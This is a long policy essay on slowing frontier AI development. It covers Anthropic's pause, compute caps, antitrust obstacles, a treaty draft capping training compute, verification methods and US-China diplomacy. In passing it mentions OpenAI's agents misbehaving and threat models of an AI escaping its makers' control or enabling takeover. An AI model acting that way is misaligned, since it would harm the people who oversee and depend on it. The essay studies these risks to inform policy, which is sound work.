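Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and publish their findings.

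Limiting how companies use their computing power might gain more time than a waiting period. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15 percent cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration of a company without a cap, that share is 64 percent. Under the cap, the company would move the excess to serving customers, safety research and other uses that do not advance the frontier. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year.

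To make a cap enforceable, Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They admit that sorting is hard because some safety research also makes models more capable, and they would count that research towards the cap. They also doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up more lasting controls. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean (elifland and romeo on LessWrong) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows development at once while a waiting period brings more of its benefit later.

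In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan questions whether slowing capability research is the best way to free computing power for safety research. Gan models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. On those assumptions, a company could get most of the available reduction in risk without delaying any models, but its customers would get less computing power, whereas Larsen and Dean would give them more. The results depend on how much safety research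 achieves, which nobody knows, and a 51 percent chance of catastrophe would still be intolerable.

### Investors and antitrust law

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors, who want new models that keep the company competitive. Amodei responds that even a short wait stops Anthropic from immediately using a new model to develop the next generation, and that the company may lengthen the wait.

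The pressure grew when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Two months earlier, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) had agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company valued on such expectations has a lot to lose if it falls behind. Its directors also have to explain any delay to shareholders who may disagree with them about the danger.

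Investors have so far shown little sign of punishing restraint. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 in the week before the second essay, but on the morning Amodei announced the delay they were up about 8 percent, at $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since shares rise for many reasons and investors may have judged the delay too small to matter. A year-long slowdown would be a much harder test of their tolerance.

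Restraint may also delay developers less than it appears to, because accidents cause delays too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might not slow development overall if it avoided such setbacks. But a company can't count on this when it decides how fast to go, because a competitor may rush without having an accident and get ahead.

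Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices and deprive customers of better products. An agreement to delay more capable models could look very similar. On 18 September, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

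According to the same report, Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, depending on the work. A company can admit evaluators or improve its security on its own, but setting a common limit on the pace of development requires competitors to discuss when they will release their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

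Many people distrust the request for a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's case for an exemption "a ruse". Competitors with permission to discuss safety could use their meetings to divide the market or keep out newcomers. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help even if the lawsuit fails, because uncertainty alone discourages cooperation between labs, as the Lawfare article argues.

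Amodei's proposed law would avoid most of this difficulty. If Congress set the waiting period, each company could obey the rule without agreeing on anything with its competitors. Elected officials would also control the pace, which would answer the question in Karpf's title. Until Congress acts, the companies can legally take most steps that don't slow them down, but they take a legal risk if they agree on steps that do.

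### Whether one company can pull the others up

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good behaviour. He calls this the "race to the top", and Anthropic has used it to justify building frontier models since its founding. When a company adopts a responsible practice and succeeds commercially, others have a reason to copy the practice. In hiring, for example, Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

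Embedded evaluators may be a recent example. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, and Amodei notes that less than three weeks later the Accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. By December six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors. But they might have done this without Anthropic's example, because the summer's incident had alarmed the public and the White House wanted something to announce. An outside auditor may also see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

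The race-to-the-top argument is weaker for slowing down than for admitting evaluators. Admitting evaluators may help a company recruit, and competitors can do the same without losing much time. But if a company delays its models, competitors can profit by not delaying theirs. Anthropic's 14-day wait will show whether a race to the top can spread a practice that slows companies down, but in early December, days after the announcement, it was too early to tell.

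Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the added speed outweighs the benefit. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and that it draws the others into both races. If he is right that the standards at the top are still far too low, the world gets faster development without adequate safety. Amodei writes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

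### Whether slowing down is enough

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's share offering, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the promises Anthropic had dropped in February. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings without agreeing on what the company should do instead.

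Häggström thinks the only safe course for the AI industry is to stop. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who would still be in danger after slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the second essay, he raised the slower speed to 85. He belongs to a camp that wants developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", because it believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do.

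Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But Anthropic alone would make that judgment, and it would have to make it against its own commercial interest.

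A comment by the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley, under StanislavKrym's post, gives a numerical case against stopping alone. If AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60 percent when another company does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. Stopping could still be the better choice if it might persuade the others to stop. But even if a joint stop guaranteed a good outcome, the chance of persuading them would have to be better than even, because at even odds stopping gives the same 80 percent chance as carrying on. This result depends mostly on the assumed gap between Anthropic and its competitors, and every developer has an interest in believing that it is the careful one. If Anthropic's figure were 65 percent, a gap of 5 points instead of 20, a one-in-eight chance of persuading the others would be enough.

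The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety will take. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland writes that this would require many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

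To deal with Chinese competition, Amodei would combine domestic rules with measures that hold China back. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, deny Chinese companies remote access to data centres, and protect American models from theft and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Parrack thinks the United States can slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. That advantage could allow the delays Amodei proposes. Lifland doubts that it could allow a delay of many years, and concludes that American companies probably cannot slow down for long enough without an agreement with China.

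## The case that governments can agree on limits and check them

Washington and Beijing would accept limits on AI only if each preferred mutual restraint to an attempt to win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that both governments should prefer restraint. The title alludes to a proposal from November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own beliefs and ask what else must be true if the case for such a programme is right. They do not try to show that superintelligence is near or that nobody could control it.

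### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

A government has reason to race to superintelligence if it believes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that a rival will probably build it if its own country doesn't, because governments understand this advantage and put their own survival first.

The belief that AI would give one country a decisive advantage rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that capability would leap suddenly, because if AI improved armed forces gradually, other countries could keep up or step in before the leader pulled away. The second is that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, because the United States would not have a decisive advantage over a country that could still destroy American cities.

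Anyone who accepts both beliefs should expect rivals to consider an attack. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might strike the data centres and chip factories early, betting that a limited conventional attack or hack would not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

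They consider three reasons a rival might not attack the project. The rival might not realise what is at stake, but then there is no race. The project might stay secret, but its data centres would be enormous, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's idea of a healthy lead, because a lead long enough to be useful for safety may also frighten a rival into attacking.

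Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think a sudden leap would make the developer more likely to lose control of the AI. They add that losing control would also do more damage, since an AI that could defeat every foreign army could defeat its makers' army too.

Even if a country escaped both dangers, the few people in charge of its AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over the rest of the world, which would make a coup much easier. A democracy that raced in order to protect democracy would also have built the system quickly, in secret and without public input.

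Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of winning the race make it a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. If winning were safe, it would be a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, and even mediocre inspections could provide that much confidence.

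The result depends heavily on how bad it is to win alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, a country would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Above 10 points, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational government would race. The government is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it stops. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

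Katzke and Futerman's argument answers Aschenbrenner well, since he holds both beliefs. It has less force against White House advisers who define winning as market share, because the two accept that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. They also assume that leaders are well informed about the danger, which does not fit a president who compares warnings about AI to hoaxes.

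### What a treaty would limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write down what governments might sign, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a much more detailed draft. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risk of extinction from AI. Their main rule limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

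- **Above 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion):** nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** the developer must show its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- **Below 10²²:** developers need no permission.

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers could give them only a little further training.

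The number of operations is a crude measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union chose one in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

To prevent secret training, the draft requires owners to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would pass the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one.

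The draft's most controversial provision bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Because algorithms improve, developers each year need only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same level of capability. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 243 times as many operations today. A cap on operations alone would therefore lose its effect, and even home computers might eventually become dangerous.

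Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It would also be hard to police, because a researcher can work out an algorithm on a whiteboard. Their plan relies on few people having the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Officials could interview these people, and their colleagues could report them.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that other states might join later. Either government could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections, although that body's director could change the limits for up to 30 days in an emergency. These vetoes might make the treaty acceptable to both governments, but they could also stop it from working. For example, the council must approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites, by consensus, so a government could block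 an inspection of its own data centres unless another provision prevented it. The other side could still use satellites and spies, which the draft explicitly allows.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its project. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would rarely need such enforcement, because no rational government would want to break it. Scher and colleagues also have to plan for governments that misjudge the danger and for countries that never sign. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Based on Raschka's figure for December 2026, it would take closer to three. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

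Under the treaty, the United States would give up its lead, everyone would go without some useful AI, and governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept these serious drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller could reasonably reject the treaty and support something milder.

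The draft may also have come too late in one respect. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research. After that, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, which is far more intrusive than controlling training. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI help suggests that such a model exists or is close.

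### What inspectors could see

A treaty like this is worth little if either side can cheat unnoticed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They assumed that a government would be willing to spend billions of dollars to evade inspectors.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Each country would declare its data centres, and inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track because there are millions of them, nobody has kept a central record, and from a distance they look like any other computer equipment.

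Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about this step. They expect satellites to spot the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need. Scher and Thiergart think this might work if a forbidden project needed more than 50,000 chips in one place, but a cheating government could divide the training among many smaller sites. Developers are getting better at this "distributed training", and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge it would make control harder.

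Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Each data centre's operator would log the work done there and show that any unexplained time was too short for a forbidden training run. An inspector could test the log by repeating some of the jobs elsewhere, but would need to see the code to do so.

Inspectors could use a less intrusive check, monitoring power use, because training and inference (running a finished model for users) draw electricity in different patterns. A cheater might defeat this check by training perhaps 20 percent more slowly, so that the pattern resembled inference. Inspectors could make this harder by reading an approved job's code once, recording its power use, and later looking for departures from that record.

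Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. However, services handling images or video might not work, and a new training method might need less communication, which would make the limit less effective.

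| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Readiness, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction of data centres, chip factories and power supplies | Whether a building contains AI chips | Under a year |
| Visits to declared data centres | The number and identity of the chips | Chips at undeclared sites | Under a year |
| Tracking and interviewing specialists | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff keep quiet | Under a year |
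| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Chips whose signals someone has faked | 2 to 4 years |
| Power readings | Whether chips appear to be training a model | Training disguised as inference | Unproven against a determined state |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot train a large model together | New methods that need less communication | Small changes to existing technology |
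| Repeating a sample of logged jobs | Whether a job took place as described | Work missing from the log | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| A sealed monitor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Weaknesses that the monitor's maker hid in it | Up to 2 years to design, then about a year to produce and fit |

Governments might also want to test each other's models. Inspectors would then need proof that the model they tested was the one in use, as well as good tests. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the science of testing was still at an early stage.

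They concluded that most of the methods they considered needed years of development, but they remained hopeful because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. In July 2026, however, *Pacing the Frontier* still said that nobody had the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Governments could start building these tools without a treaty, because many of the same methods could enforce domestic rules. The job logs that Larsen and Dean want American companies to keep would be a good trial.

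### What past arms control suggests

Relying on physical access creates a problem much older than AI. In a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector has to see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise, but the same inspection may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. If no inspection can confirm compliance without revealing such weaknesses, a government may prefer to pay for an arms race.

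The trade-off is severe for AI because the most informative checks are also the most intrusive. Scher and Thiergart expect that a model's code and weights could become as sensitive as the locations of a country's nuclear weapons. This makes methods that don't require access to code, such as limits on connections, much more attractive than they would be on technical merit alone.

Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the "AI cartel", have found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. That is plausible for a separate government project, but in 2026 the companies closest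 to superintelligence also sell models to the public, and their next commercial model may be the next step towards it. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping training away from the computers that run military AI, which would protect military secrets but not commercial ones.

Whether arms control succeeds also depends on a weapon's military value. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that most countries have given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept theirs, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons "that are not especially valuable". Superintelligence would be the most valuable weapon if it really gave a decisive advantage.

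The nuclear record also offers some encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union refused to give up their nuclear weapons, but they signed a series of complicated treaties limiting missiles and warheads. According to Lamberth and Scharre, it helped that only two countries had to agree and that the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime. The two governments relied on their own intelligence to check some of these treaties. AI also has two leading powers, but a cap on training would have to restrain private companies as well, and eventually other countries.

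Countries keep agreements largely because they expect others to retaliate if they don't. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Even an accidental violation can therefore end an agreement. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War until August 1940, when German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. An AI treaty would need a way to deal with a company's accidental violation before the other government decided the agreement was a sham.

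Simple bans tend to last longer than rules with exceptions, but new technologies are hard to define. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only in projectiles, so Germany did not technically break any rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Developers could evade a treaty that capped only training in a similar way, by looking for gains elsewhere. Scher and colleagues' draft is broad partly because of this danger, but every activity it adds gives inspectors more to check.

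Lamberth and Scharre are sceptical of inspecting software, because a country can update it as soon as the inspectors leave. They suggest controlling things that are harder to change, including computing hardware. They note that governments have banned some weapons, such as blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space, before armies came to depend on them. This makes a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has yet, more promising than a ban on military AI, which armed forces already use.

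The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons completely but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly under the cover of a civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials were suspicious, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

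The case counts against Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that rational governments could rely largely on each other's good sense. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet officials had not believed that the United States had ended its own programme. If so, they cheated because they expected the other side to cheat, as a trust dilemma predicts. Inspections might have removed that reason for cheating. The case also supports Scher and Thiergart's interest in whistleblowers, although the whistleblower in this case came forward only after 17 years.

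### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, but so far they have not agreed to limit AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials think the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off implies that the prospect of giving away that insight would make Beijing cautious.

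A week before Xi's visit to Washington in September, each country still saw the other as the obstacle to a global safety strategy, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). At the three-day summit, the two governments set up an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

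The White House said that the American and Chinese leaders had both adopted "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. But the Chinese government's English statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI". The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty that banned superintelligence and allowed ordinary AI.

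The incident channel is close to what Zhang and Du recommend, and it could lead to further agreements. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control agreements often grow out of earlier ones. But the channel does not slow AI development in either country or require either government to let the other inspect anything.

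China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But on 29 September, the day the AI companies signed the White House accord, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

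The two countries launched the dialogue anyway, Bessent said on 11 November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Eight days later Trump and Xi met again, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*.

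Trump objects that cooperation would make American companies lose their lead. He has not complained that China would cheat on an agreement, so better inspections would not answer his objection. Xi's position is easier to take, because a country that is behind has less to lose from limits on the one ahead, and he can call for coordination without agreeing to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

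## The case that preparing for the feared race is wasteful

When Trump refuses to work with Xi on AI because it would hurt American companies, he assumes that the United States is in a race and that its lead is worth protecting. Critics of both assumptions argue that much of what governments and companies do to prepare for a race wastes money or makes AI more dangerous.

People who consider the preparation wasteful make three claims that are easy to confuse: that there is no race in the ordinary sense of the word, that speed doesn't benefit even the side that wins, and that talk of a race causes one. A person can accept any of these without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

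### Whether there is a race

Arbel and Tokson deny that AI is a race, partly because a leader's knowledge spreads quickly. They cite Google, which in 2017 published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Competitors can also learn by questioning a finished model. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese developers conducted with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its competitors too.

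Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the leading company can lock in its customers. A social network becomes more useful as a person's friends join it, but an AI model has little of this advantage, so customers can leave for a cheaper one. They admit that strong arguments exist on both sides about whether AI companies will find some lasting advantage. They conclude that an American lead is worth having, like a lead in any other global industry, but that the costs and benefits of AI should still be weighed as usual.

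These arguments are more about what a race could achieve than whether one is happening. Supermarkets can undercut each other for decades without any of them winning. If AI companies speed up because they fear each other, they are in a capabilities race, even if it has no end point and every lead is short.

Scharre's claim that there is no AI arms race is about armed forces. It rested on AI's small share of the American defence budget, which was still roughly 1 percent in October 2025, but that evidence has weakened. The Pentagon has requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, including $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. That is about 4 percent of the total, although the category is broader than AI and $46 billion of it is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" that would take several years to build. The request for the Pentagon's autonomous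 warfare group rose even faster, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts the increase in the whole budget at about 42 percent, compared with Wallace's arms race threshold of 10 percent after inflation.

Congress may not approve most of the increase. The total includes $350 billion that depends on a separate bill. Trump renewed his call for it on 12 November, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) described the full request as a long shot. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation*, 2026). Without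 it, the budget would grow by about 8 percent before inflation, below Wallace's threshold. Only $1 billion of the autonomous warfare group's money is in the base budget, though senators want to move nearly $69 billion of the extra request there and prioritise drones, munitions and missile defence.

Even the full increase would not prove an arms race, because Wallace also required that a rival be doing the same and that the rivalry be the cause. The American request also pays for ships, barracks and higher wages, and Rogers wanted any extra bill to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. But AI's small share of military spending, which was Scharre's best evidence, is no longer enough to settle whether there is an arms race.

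Another of Scharre's arguments has held up better. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre called the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition". Armies gain more from working out how to use a new weapon than from having it first. The first armies with tanks still had to learn how to use them. If the same is true of AI, a government that buys thousands of autonomous drones before its officers know how to use them gets less security than one would expect from the amount it spent.

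### Whether speed helps the winner

The researcher Katja Grace accepts that people are racing to build AI and asks whether racing is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines champions playing chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters, because winning at chess gets them nothing.

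Her main image is of several cities, each racing to haul a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and nobody has looked inside. If the horses hold soldiers, the fastest city falls first. A city can't learn what is inside its own horse by watching its neighbours haul theirs in.

The distinction matters because leaders use the race to justify imposing large risks on other people for the sake of speed. They also use it to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, since they assume the rivals are committed to winning. Both decisions make sense only if going fast brings an advantage, and a rival's speed doesn't show that it does.

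Grace claims only that speed is not clearly good, and the horse analogy supports only that, since a city that was almost sure its horse held treasure would be right to hurry. With AI, there is good reason to doubt that the outcome will be good. In the 2023 TIME essay, Grace reported a survey of more than 550 AI researchers in which nearly half saw at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction.

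Unlike a city that leaves the Trojan horse outside, a country that holds back on AI may still suffer if another country's AI escapes control. Grace's earlier analogy, from the TIME essay, fits this better. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and everyone could reach them by walking carefully. One person decides to sprint because Bob, who is clumsier, might. If the ice breaks, the careful walkers fall in too, so holding back protects a person only if it makes Bob less likely to sprint.

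Moving fast can also benefit only the people who choose to do it. Grace writes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but can matter a great deal to a researcher or investor who hopes for fame or money. Hurrying may be in that person's selfish interest even when the company's country would be better off waiting.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the newest academic version of the argument, gives more weight to the fear of losing. It quotes a prediction by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. An official who thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction won't be convinced by Grace's doubts about the prize. Convincing that official requires showing that defeat would be survivable or that the rival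 could be persuaded to stop.

### How talk of a race could start one

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an essay for Palladium magazine, explains how a false belief in a race could make itself true:

1. AI companies and their investors tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive and perhaps irreversible advantage. A few years earlier they had mostly described AI as a benefit to all humanity.
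2. Chinese leaders hear the message too. If they believe it, falling behind means permanent subjection, so they must either catch up or stop the technology from advancing.
3. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which seems to confirm their fears.
4. China retaliates. It has limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry.
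5. American officials take the response as proof that China is racing, and push harder.

In Werner's worst case, China tries to halt AI development by disrupting the supply of chips, perhaps by attacking Taiwan, where many of the most advanced ones are made.

Companies have a motive to start this cycle. Werner thinks that appealing to hostility toward China is practically the only way left to win both American parties' support for large public investments, and cites an article in which Altman called for massive spending on AI infrastructure. Some people who make this argument believe it, and Werner agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead. Werner also concedes that the alarm would be reasonable if China were fully committed and the US government were paying no attention, but in 2024 China appeared to be about a year behind.

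Each step is plausible, but it is harder to show that one led to the next. The $47.5 billion fund was China's third round of state investment in chips in a decade, and the first two came before the companies changed their message. Export controls also give Beijing a reason to make its own chips, because they hurt Chinese firms whether or not anyone in Washington talks about a race. The controls may therefore influence China's chip policy more than the talk does.

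The two years since Werner's essay provide a rough test of the fear that talk of a race would cause one. Such talk increased, and "winning the race" became the official aim of the United States. Yet in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found no clear sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they warned that it might feel compelled to try if the idea of a race took hold. They also noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is surprising if it is trying to win. If they are right about both countries, talk of a race is a slower or weaker cause of one than Werner feared.

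### Three kinds of waste

Preparing for a race is most plainly wasteful when the threat never appears, as when the United States built missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Less of the money is lost if what it bought can be put to other uses. A data centre built to beat China can still serve hospitals, while a weapon designed for one enemy may have no other use.

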